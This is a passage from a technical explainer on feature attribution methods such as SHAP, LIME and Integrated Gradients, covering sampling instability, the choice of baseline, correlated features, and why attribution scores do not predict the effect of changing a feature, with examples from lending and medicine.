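The simplest remedy is to avoid sampling. A team with a tree model can use TreeSHAP and keep the same background dataset for every explanation. Fixing the random seed can also make a sampled explanation repeatable, but it does so by repeating the same random draw, and another seed might have given different reasons.

Using more background rows reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. For FT-Transformer on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, going from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. The increase also requires 16 times as many model evaluations. If the time grew in proportion, a ten-second explanation would take nearly three minutes.

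Choosing the rows more carefully also helps. The Compress Then Explain method picks a small set of rows that closely matches the full training data. With 100 such rows, the leading feature differed in 32.0% of run pairs, compared with 42.9% for random rows. However, 62% of borrowers still had a different leading feature in at least one of the five runs. For LIME, one proposal replaces the random copies with real training rows. Visani and colleagues note that this gives stable scores but may fit the model badly where there are few rows.

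Users can also report the uncertainty instead of trying to remove it. In 2021, Slack and colleagues proposed a statistical method that gives each score an interval, but Hwang and colleagues point out that its evaluation didn't cover changes in rank. Hwang's group suggests running the explainer several times and showing how both the scores and the ranks vary. The table is their report for the German applicant with the 94% risk.

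| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Current account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Size of loan | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
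| Existing credit | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Someone who had seen only one of the five runs might have told the applicant that existing credit was a main reason for the refusal, but a reader of this table would not. Hwang and colleagues suggest treating a feature as stable if it makes the top three in at least four of five runs, though they haven't tested whether this rule is safe. This applicant is an unusually bad case, with no stable features by that rule, while the median applicant in the dataset had three.

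Five runs take five times as long as one, but averaging them improves the scores. If KernelSHAP tests every group of features, averaging five runs with 100 background rows each gives the same result as one run with all 500 rows. The separate runs also show how much the scores vary, which a single large run would not.

This reasoning applies only to repeated explanations of the same model. Averaging across retrained models can give a list that describes none of them, so Bensmail recommends also reporting how much of the list appears in the closest single model. In a reconstruction of a published study that retrained the model on 20 different samples of the patients, only 23 of the 50 genes on the averaged list appeared in the closest model's list.

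## How does the choice of baseline change the answer?

An attribution explains the difference between one prediction and another, so it depends on what the prediction is compared with. In the lending model, the applicant with a high income and low debt scores 80. When the applicant is compared with someone with a low income and high debt, income gets 40 points and debt gets 20. When the comparison is with someone with a high income and high debt, who scores 50, income gets 0 because both people have a high income, and debt gets all 30 points of the difference.

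| Compared with | Their score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| High income, high debt | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Low income, low debt | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| High income, low debt | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the first kind, half the second | 35 (average) | 20 | 25 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, and every row is correct. The scores in the last row are the averages of those in the first two. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that marginal Shapley values against a background dataset are always the average of the values against each of its rows.

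People often recommend Shapley values because they are the only attribution rule that satisfies a set of axioms. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that researchers have applied this rule to models in many ways, with very different results. They argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. "Meaningless" is a little strong, because the axioms do determine the scores once someone has chosen a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

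### Zero and the average

Setting every absent feature to zero is easy, but zero can be an impossible value or a meaningful one. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of blood sugar in a medical model. A level of zero would be fatal, so it is a strange way to represent an unknown level. And if a patient's level really were zero, the method would attribute none of the high predicted risk to it, because it would equal the baseline.

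The meaning of zero can also depend on how the data are coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model that gives men a prediction 10 lower than otherwise identical women. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if the data use 0 for men, and −10 if they use 1. The same thing happens in the lending model, which uses 1 for low debt. If a programmer reverses the coding, so that 0 means low debt, and adjusts the formula to give the same predictions, the all-zeros baseline becomes a person with a low income and low debt. The applicant's scores then change from 40 and 20 to 50 and 0.

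Using each feature's average as the baseline avoids this problem for linear models. In Chen and colleagues' example, gender then gets the same score under either coding. But the average of a yes-or-no feature is a value nobody has, such as "half female and half male", and for unordered categories such as regions, an average has no sensible meaning.

With a tree model, a small change in such values can change the scores sharply. Suppose the lender's tree treats any value above 0.5 as a 1. If 49% of applicants have high incomes and 49% have low debt, the tree treats the average applicant as someone with a low income and high debt, and the scores for income and debt are 40 and 20. If the share with high incomes rises to 51%, the average applicant counts as high-income, and the scores become 0 and 30.

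### A sample of the training data

With a random sample of training rows as the baseline, SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the usual one. The sample's feature values all come from real cases, although SHAP may combine them in unrealistic ways. *RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference as long as the two have similar distributions.

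Drawing baseline values evenly from each feature's whole range can produce irrelevant comparisons. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning more than $50,000. With real people as the background, marital status had the largest score, −0.10, and capital gains had −0.03. With evenly drawn values, capital gains had −0.79 and the other scores were small. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the dataset. An evenly drawn value is almost never zero, so nearly every comparison was with an imaginary person who had gains.

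Real data can mislead too, because a feature gets little credit if most of the background shares its value. In another of Merrick and Taly's examples, a moving company's model recommends only men who lift well. Ninety percent of the applicants are men, and half of all applicants are men who lift well. For one of these men, KernelSHAP's value function gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting well. Someone checking for discrimination might conclude that gender hardly matters, even though the model rejects every woman. Comparing him with a woman who lifts well would be more informative, because gender would then account for the whole difference.

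An average over many rows can also hide large effects that cancel out. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. The average score was 47 for temperature and only 3 for the time of day. But the time of day had the largest score in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, positive in some and negative in others. Merrick and Taly recommend checking how much the scores vary before relying on the average, and suggest grouping background rows that give similar explanations.

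### A chosen group

A rejected borrower probably wants to know how they differed from people who got a loan, not from applicants in general. Merrick and Taly tested both comparisons on a model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. The model predicted a 0.28 risk of default for one rejected borrower.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
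| Average predicted risk in the group | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Score for recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Score for address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Score for debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Score for credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Score for income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The choice of baseline would change the reasons given by a lender that lists four, because three of the features have scores of about zero in the first comparison. A lender that gives only one reason would cite recently opened accounts with either baseline, since they rank first in both comparisons.

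The comparison group can also change the main reason given for a rejection. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained a boosted-tree model on simulated credit records. One rejected applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the missed payments contributed most to the worse score. The second comparison was with people who had narrowly passed but had payment histories more like the applicant's. They used 27% of their revolving credit on average, and the applicant's higher use became the main reason.

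The second comparison shows what separated the applicant from similar people who were approved, so it isn't obviously worse. But it leaves out anything the applicant shares with that group, including factors that lowered the score a lot. A US lender might also struggle to argue that this method gives results substantially similar to the CFPB's own.

Sometimes people choose a baseline so that the features it shares with the input get little or no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that when a lender rejects someone, the baseline could match the applicant on features they can't change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to features they can change. This may be useful to the applicant, but an auditor checking whether age counted against the applicant would need a different baseline. Similarly, Chen and colleagues describe explaining an older man's risk of death by comparing him with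 other older men. His age and sex then get little credit, because the comparison is meant to show what else is unusual about him.

For neural networks, *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) proposes searching for a baseline on the model's decision boundary, where two classes score equally. This is similar to comparing an applicant with people who barely passed. The method picks a separate baseline for each input, so two explanations may not share a point of comparison.

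### Why black pixels get no credit

Practitioners often use a completely black image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel and the baseline. For a black pixel this difference is zero, so its score is zero however much the model relies on it. Sturmfels and colleagues show a photograph of a killer whale that a network classified correctly, but the heatmap didn't highlight the black parts of the whale.

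A white baseline has a similar problem, because it gives no credit to white pixels. The scores still add up to the difference between the predictions for the image and the baseline, so checking the total won't reveal the fault. Sturmfels and colleagues considered several other baselines, each with its own drawback.

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The valid image that differs most from the original | Contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent missing information |
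| A blurred copy of the original | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the original by chance and get little credit |
| Many training images, with the scores averaged | Needs more samples to give accurate scores |

Sturmfels and colleagues then tested the baselines on 1,000 images by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the network's output for the correct class fell. Training images and evenly distributed noise did well. The blurred baseline did just as well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them. Removing a pixel also means replacing it with something, so such tests may favour a baseline that uses the same replacement. The researchers didn't find a best baseline.

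Newer tests have also found large effects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 images using DiffID, a faithfulness measure where higher is better. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345. It beat a rival method, GIG, with the all-zero and blurred baselines but lost slightly with the average colour (0.325 against 0.332), so a researcher who tested only one baseline could reach the wrong conclusion about which method is better.

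Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and a missing word could be a list of zeros, the average word, the network's symbol for a hidden word, or its symbol for empty space. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared these four by the model's output for the baseline itself. The list of zeros consistently did better than the symbol for hidden words. The average word gave the highest outputs on long texts, which makes it a poor stand-in for "no information".

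### Eight versions on the same data

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues sort the eight versions of Shapley values in their risk-decision experiment into three groups. *Referenced* versions use values someone sets in advance, *empirical* versions use values from the data, and *counterfactual* versions use cases chosen based on the model's output.

Before studying people's reactions, the researchers measured how the versions behaved on five datasets, using two types of model for each. The first three measures in the table are average ranks among the eight versions, where 1 is best. Concentration is how much a few features dominate the explanation. Stability is how little the scores change after a small change to the input, relative to the change in the prediction. Contrast is how much the scores change when the input changes enough to reverse the decision. The last two columns give results from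 the tests that remove features in order of importance (lower is better) and add them back (higher is better).

| Group | Version | Concentration | Stability | Contrast | Removal | Adding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referenced | Zero baseline | 3.97 | 4.10 | 4.40 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| | Mean baseline | 4.39 | 5.21 | 4.65 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| | Uniform | 5.25 | 2.81 | 6.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Empirical | Marginal | 4.40 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
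| | Joint-marginal | 4.98 | 3.51 | 5.38 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| | Conditional | 5.68 | 4.73 | 3.92 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 5.17 | 5.21 | 5.94 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| | Filtered conditional | 2.15 | 6.77 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

The filtered conditional version ranked first on three of the five measures but was the least stable. The uniform version was the most stable but ranked last for contrast. Marginal and joint-marginal values gave similar explanations and had no extreme results, which may make them a reasonable default.

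Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more concentrated explanations are more sensitive to small changes. The evidence for this in the table comes mainly from the filtered conditional version. The other seven versions show almost no relationship between the two ranks, and the results varied a lot between datasets and models.

The researchers trained neural networks to estimate all eight versions in the same way, so that differences in sampling wouldn't distort the comparison. The estimated top feature matched KernelSHAP's in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, but only 63% for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual ones. Some of the apparent behaviour of those two versions may therefore come from estimation errors.

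### Choosing the baseline for the question

Merrick and Taly don't consider dependence on a baseline a flaw. They cite psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising result by contrasting it with a normal one. If a student asks why grading software gave their work a B+, the useful comparison is with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everyone's work. So Merrick and Taly want the person asking for the explanation to choose the comparison, rather than rely on the attribution tool's default.

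Many researchers have looked for a neutral baseline input that contains no information, and the original rules for Integrated Gradients called for one that gives an output near zero. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects that rule, using the example of a model that draws boxes around objects, where a black image doesn't make the box coordinates zero. It argues that any baseline is allowed, as long as people read the scores as explaining the difference from that baseline.

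The argument is convincing when the question is clear, as when a lender rejects someone, but weaker when several comparisons seem equally sensible. Sundararajan and Najmi call the choice of baseline "useful flexibility" but acknowledge that users must do extra work to choose one and interpret the results. When no single baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over many, though someone must still choose which ones to include.

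The person choosing the baseline may also have an interest in the result. A lender that compared older applicants only with other older applicants could make age almost disappear from its explanations without changing the model. Readers need to know which comparison the lender used, and the base value on a SHAP plot isn't enough to identify it. For the applicant who scored 80, two different backgrounds can both give a base value of 50. If everyone in the background has a high income and high debt, income gets 0 and debt gets 30. If half have a low income and high debt, and the other half have a high income and low debt, income gets 20 and debt gets 10.

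## What goes wrong when features are correlated?

When two features carry much of the same information, a model can rely on either one and make nearly the same predictions, so there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit between them. Marginal Shapley values depend only on how the model's output responds to each feature, while conditional values also depend on the statistical relationships between features.

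Suppose a lender records whether an applicant has a job in two columns, one from the application form and one from a payroll check. Each column is 1 for a job and 0 for no job. The columns always agree, and half of the applicants have a job. The model is

score = 100·form

and it ignores the payroll column. An applicant with a job scores 100 and the average score is 50, so there are 50 points to explain. The table shows the average output when only some features are known.

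| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Form | 100 | 100 |
| Payroll | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The two versions differ only when payroll alone is known. The marginal version fills in the form column using all applicants, half of whom have a 0 in that column. The conditional version uses only applicants with a 1 in the payroll column, all of whom also have a 1 in the form column.

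- Marginal: if form comes first, it earns 100 − 50 = 50 and payroll then adds 0. If payroll comes first, it earns 50 − 50 = 0 and form then adds 50. The averages are 50 for form and 0 for payroll.
- Conditional: whichever column comes first earns 100 − 50 = 50, and the other adds 0. The averages are 25 and 25.

Two other models would give every real applicant the same score as this one.

| Model | Marginal: form | Marginal: payroll | Conditional: form | Conditional: payroll |
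|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100·form | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 100·payroll | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 50·form + 50·payroll | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The marginal values show which column the model uses, and an engineer would want to know this if the payroll database failed. But someone who saw a value of 0 for payroll might wrongly conclude that payroll records are unrelated to an applicant's score.

### Combinations that never occur

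To compute the marginal value for payroll, SHAP has to run the model on an applicant who has a job according to payroll but not according to the form, and no such applicant exists. Exact copies are unusual, but the same thing happens if a lender's features include debt, income and the ratio of the two, because SHAP may combine one person's debt and income with another person's ratio. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with a scatter plot of two correlated features, in which many of the points that marginal averaging uses lie well outside the training data.

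A model's output for such inputs can be almost arbitrary, because nothing in training constrained it. Suppose the lender's model is instead

score = 100·form + 100·form·(1 − payroll)

The extra term is zero for every real applicant. It changes the score only for an impossible applicant, one with a job on the form and none on payroll, who scores 200. When only form is known, the marginal average is now (200 + 100) / 2 = 150, and the marginal values become 75 for form and −25 for payroll. A payroll record of a job seems to count against the applicant, although it has never lowered a real applicant's score. The conditional values are still 25 and 25.

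People can also exploit this weakness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial rows that KernelSHAP uses. KernelSHAP's explanations therefore made the models look fair.

LIME has the same problem, because it draws each feature's value independently of the others. If it gave all four combinations of form and payroll equal weight, its coefficients for the model with the extra term would be 150 for form and −50 for payroll. Using only real applicants would remove the impossible combinations, but the two columns would then always match, so any pair of coefficients adding up to 100 would fit perfectly and LIME could not separate their effects.

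Even a stable LIME coefficient is hard to interpret when features are correlated, because it describes what happens if one feature changes and the others stay the same. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, point out that this is unrealistic for features such as high cholesterol and body mass index, which may change together.

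### Credit for unused and repeated features

Conditional values avoid impossible combinations of features, but they can be nonzero for features the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then computed values for those features and for BMI, which the model didn't use. BMI's marginal values were zero, but its conditional values were not, and the other features' conditional values were relatively lower.

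Conditional values can help auditors check for discrimination. If a lender removes ethnicity from its model but postcode acts as a stand-in, conditional values may still give ethnicity some credit, while marginal values will always give it none. But the auditor has to think of including ethnicity in the analysis, and Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find stand-ins.

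Adding a feature to the explanation can change the other features' scores even if the model stays the same. In the earlier lending model with income and debt, comparing the applicant who scored 80 with all four kinds of applicant gives income 22.5 points and debt 12.5. If the explanation includes a second, identical debt column, the conditional values are 23.3 for income and 5.8 for each debt column. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect in general and warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers.

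Sharing credit can also make an important fact look minor. Suppose a lender's score gives 100 points for having a job and 60 for owning a home. Half of applicants have jobs, half own homes, and the two are independent. For an applicant with both, the job gets 50 points of credit and the home gets 30. If the lender records the job in two columns that share the credit, each column gets 25 and the home ranks first. This happens with conditional values, and also with marginal values if the model uses both columns equally.

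Removing a feature and retraining the model doesn't solve the problem. If the lender removed either job column, the new model could use the other and be just as accurate, so each column would look worthless. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows a milder version in a simulation. A method that measures how much worse predictions get without a feature correctly identified the important feature when its correlation with another was 0.2, but the feature's measured importance shrank when the correlation was 0.8.

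### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about which kind of Shapley value is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal values, using an example like the two job columns. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of how the features affect each other in the outside world. To find an input's effect, they set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they normally would, without adjusting them to match, which gives the marginal average. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with conditional values, but the marginal values they used as an approximation were correct, so bringing the approximation closer to conditional values makes SHAP worse.

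Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) developed that kind of improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They argue that v(S) should be the best guess of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional average has the smallest expected squared error of any such guess. The marginal average is a worse guess because it includes people who could not exist.

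In one simulation with ten correlated features, KernelSHAP's average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best of the proposed alternatives. The same study compared KernelSHAP with one of these alternatives on a mortgage-default model with 28 features describing customers' bank accounts. The two methods agreed closely on features that were almost independent of the rest, but not on several of the correlated ones. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most according to the alternative method lowered it most according to KernelSHAP.

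These experiments can't settle the dispute, because each side measured error against its own definition of the correct value. Aas and colleagues used conditional values as the "true" values in their simulations. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and found marginal values more accurate, but they defined the correct value as a feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the marginal value.

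Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants scores that are true to the model or true to the data. They tested this on two problems:

- For loans, they trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then changed up to ten features to their average values, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.
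- For biology, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40.

The loan test favours marginal values by design, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value measures the effect of changing that feature to its average and leaving the others alone. The gene test is fairer because the researchers chose the 40 genes independently of either definition, though the drug response was simulated.

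Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a catch-22. Marginal values can depend on how the model behaves on inputs it has learned almost nothing about. Conditional values require a separate model of how the features are related and a decision about which features to include. Kumar and colleagues therefore advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

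Marginal values may suit loan refusals, because the CFPB requires the reasons given to relate to factors the model scored, but only if impossible combinations of features haven't distorted the values. They are also useful for debugging, since they can show whether a model uses weight or BMI, as Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on algorithms. A biologist choosing genes to study has more reason to prefer conditional values, because a gene may be worth testing even if the model doesn't use it.

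### Which version does TreeSHAP compute?

KernelSHAP computes marginal values, and so does TreeSHAP by default if the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise TreeSHAP uses the training-row counts stored in the trees, a mode called "tree_path_dependent" in SHAP's documentation. This mode can't convert an XGBoost classifier's log-odds into probabilities, so explaining the probabilities requires background data.

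TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode captures only part of the relationship between features, although some researchers describe it as conditional. A tree for the model 100·form splits only on form. If payroll alone is known, TreeSHAP follows both branches and gets the average of 50, so form scores 50 and payroll scores 0, as with marginal values. In the simulation mentioned above, Aas and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's error was 1.181, almost the same as KernelSHAP's. Users who want conditional values need a different tool, such as shapr, the R package from Aas and colleagues.

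### Features that help without predicting anything

A suppressor variable improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature, even though it may have no relationship with the outcome itself. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula,

glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise

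where diabetes is 1 or 0. Breakfast has nothing to do with who has diabetes, but it affects how to read the test.

| Carbohydrates eaten | Expected glucose without diabetes | Expected glucose with diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 133 |
| 60 | 109 | 149 |
| 100 | 125 | 165 |

A blood sugar reading of 130 suggests diabetes after a small breakfast but is close to normal after a large one. A good model will therefore lower the predicted risk for someone who ate a lot, and carbohydrates will get a negative Shapley value. That value describes the model correctly, but a reader could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

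Marginal values have the same problem. A linear model that corrects for breakfast needs a negative coefficient for carbohydrates, so the marginal values for carbohydrates aren't zero either. Scoring each feature only by its own relationship with the outcome gives breakfast a score of zero, but it misses features that matter only in combination. For example, if a machine fails whenever two switches are in different positions, and each switch is on half the time independently of the other, neither switch predicts failure by itself.

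Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that treats the other features as if someone had set their values rather than observed them. If someone fixed the glucose reading at 130, it would no longer contain information about diabetes, so breakfast could not help to interpret it and would get a score of zero. The user must know which features cause which, and the method assumes there are no hidden common causes.

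### How much do rankings change?

Correlation can make the order of two similar features almost random. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, retrained boosted-tree models with different random seeds and ranked the features by average TreeSHAP value. They measured how often two models ranked a pair of features in opposite orders. A rate of 50% would mean the order was random.

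| Data | Pair of features | Correlation | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Features in the same correlated group | 0.9 | 48% |
| Breast cancer | Largest perimeter and largest area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Breast cancer | Average area and average concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Simulated credit | Income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated credit | Income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

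Two highly correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they are also about equally important to the models. In Lending Club data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

Part of the cause is that boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use one of two similar features, less remains for the other to explain. A formula that fits the simulations that used the simplest trees implies that, at a correlation of 0.9, the favoured feature gets about twice as much credit as the other.

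Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They somewhat overestimated the effect of retraining in their main experiments, because each new seed also changed the rows used to train and explain the model. When they kept the rows fixed for the breast cancer data, the number of pairs of features that changed order more than 10% of the time fell from 162 of 435 to 102.

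One simulation modeled a lender with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus. Among 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 retrained models. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which a lender could avoid by giving "income" as the reason.

Caraker and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. For example, if the model 100·payroll replaces 100·form, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them, unless it reports a tie. A lender can still explain the particular model that refused someone, but the ranking isn't a reliable guide to the data or to the next version of the model.

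A feature's rank can also depend on the type of model. Salih and colleagues trained four kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack. BMI ranked third in one and last in two others, although the models were about equally accurate.

Averaging SHAP values over many retrained models makes feature rankings more stable. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that averaging raised a stability score from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices, where rankings were already stable. Ranking very similar features may take many models. The order of largest perimeter and largest area still differed between 25-model averages 30% of the time. The average can also fail to describe any of the individual models, as Bensmail found with genes.

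### Remedies and their limits

Grouping correlated features is often the simplest remedy. Aas and colleagues sorted their 28 banking features into 12 groups by how strongly they were correlated, and added up the scores in each group. For the applicant with a job and a home, adding the scores of the two job columns gives 50 points again, which puts the job back above the home. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total and telling readers that the order within the group is unstable.

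Adding up the scores afterwards doesn't always undo the effect of a duplicate. In the lending model with two debt columns, the debt scores add up to 11.7, but debt got 12.5 before the column was duplicated. *groupShapley* (2021) instead computes Shapley values for whole groups, which gives the two debt columns a joint score of 12.5. Either way, someone has to decide how strong a correlation justifies a group, and positive and negative scores within a group can cancel out. A group score also can't show whether the model used postcode or ethnicity, which an auditor may need to know.

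Conditional estimators remove the impossible combinations, but estimating how every group of features depends on every other is difficult. Aas and colleagues found that assuming a bell-shaped distribution worked well when the data had one, but averaging over similar training rows worked better when the data formed two separate clusters. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that conditional values are hard to estimate when there are many features.

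A faster option is to train a model that spreads its reliance across correlated features. The lasso's penalty depends on the sum of the coefficients' sizes, so it is the same for 100·form as for 50·form + 50·payroll. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which is 100² = 10,000 for the first model and 50² + 50² = 5,000 for the second, so the even split has the lower total penalty. In the gene experiment, marginal values identified more of the 40 genes with an elastic net than with a lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours. But this approach changes the model, so it can't help explain one that a lender has already used.

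Practitioners can also use knowledge of causes to divide the credit. Suppose applicants copy their answer on the form from the payroll record. A method by Frye and others, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Payroll then gets all 50 points, even if the model uses only the form. In a presentation on causal Shapley values, Bucur (2025) sets out three possible splits for two dependent features: all the credit to the feature the model uses, an even split, or the shared part to the root cause. The form column could therefore get 50, 25 or 0 points. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the user's assumptions a serious limitation.

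Exact duplicates are easier to handle, because the lender can drop one column and retrain without losing any information. But someone has to notice the duplicate first, and only five of the 21 data scientists in the two observation studies noticed the repeated education column. Dropping a near-duplicate can make the model somewhat less accurate, and much of the dropped feature's attribution shifts to the one that remains. If a health model uses BMI but not waist size, part of BMI's score may reflect what waist size would have contributed.

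## Does a high score mean that changing the feature would change the outcome?

No. An attribution score measures what a feature contributed to one prediction, compared with a baseline. People often read it as a forecast of what would happen if the feature changed. A lender might make any of three claims about an applicant's guarantor, the person who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't:

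- The guarantor contributed 30 points to the applicant's score.
- Without the guarantor, the score would be lower.
- Without the guarantor, the applicant would be less likely to repay.

A feature can have a high attribution score even when changing it alone would not change the outcome. Suppose a model gives a score of 80 to anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and 20 to everyone else. An applicant has both, and the baseline is someone with neither. If income is added first, it raises the score from 20 to 80 and the guarantor adds nothing. If the guarantor is added first, income adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 30 points. But if the applicant lost only one of them, the score would still be 80, because the other is enough.

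A score of zero can be just as misleading. An applicant with neither advantage scores the same as the baseline, so both features get 0 points, even though gaining either one would add 60.

LIME with a very narrow width would give both features a score of 0 for the applicant who has both, because it would then count only copies with a single change. Those scores correctly predict that losing just one of the features would not change the outcome, but a reader might conclude that neither feature had mattered.

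According to Sarpong and Commey, published papers have claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. This is wrong even for a linear model, where a SHAP value depends on both the feature's coefficient and how far the feature is from its average.

### Same score, opposite effects

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem extends well beyond a few examples. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the baseline prediction. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

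Three models whose only feature is income illustrate this. The applicant earns $60,000, and the baseline is someone who earns $20,000. Each model's output changes linearly between the incomes in the table.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at $20,000 (baseline) | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Output at $50,000 | 42.5 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Output at $60,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output at $70,000 | 57.5 | 40 | 57.5 |
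| Attribution for income | 30 | 30 | −30 |
| Effect of earning $10,000 more | +7.5 | −10 | +7.5 |

Models A and B give income the same attribution, but a pay rise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant but give income opposite attributions. The scores depend on each model's output at the baseline income, $40,000 away, which doesn't affect what another $10,000 would do for the applicant.

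Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a model can be built to combine any attribution with any behaviour near the applicant. A person who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing. If a rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to identify a rising model at least 70% of the time, it can't also be guaranteed to identify a falling one more than 30% of the time. Guessing "rising" 70% of the time without looking at the scores would do as well.

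The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range in question. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do show the effect of changing a feature.

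The theorem concerns the worst case, and a model trained on real data may never behave like Model B. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then tested whether they could predict from the attributions if increasing the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

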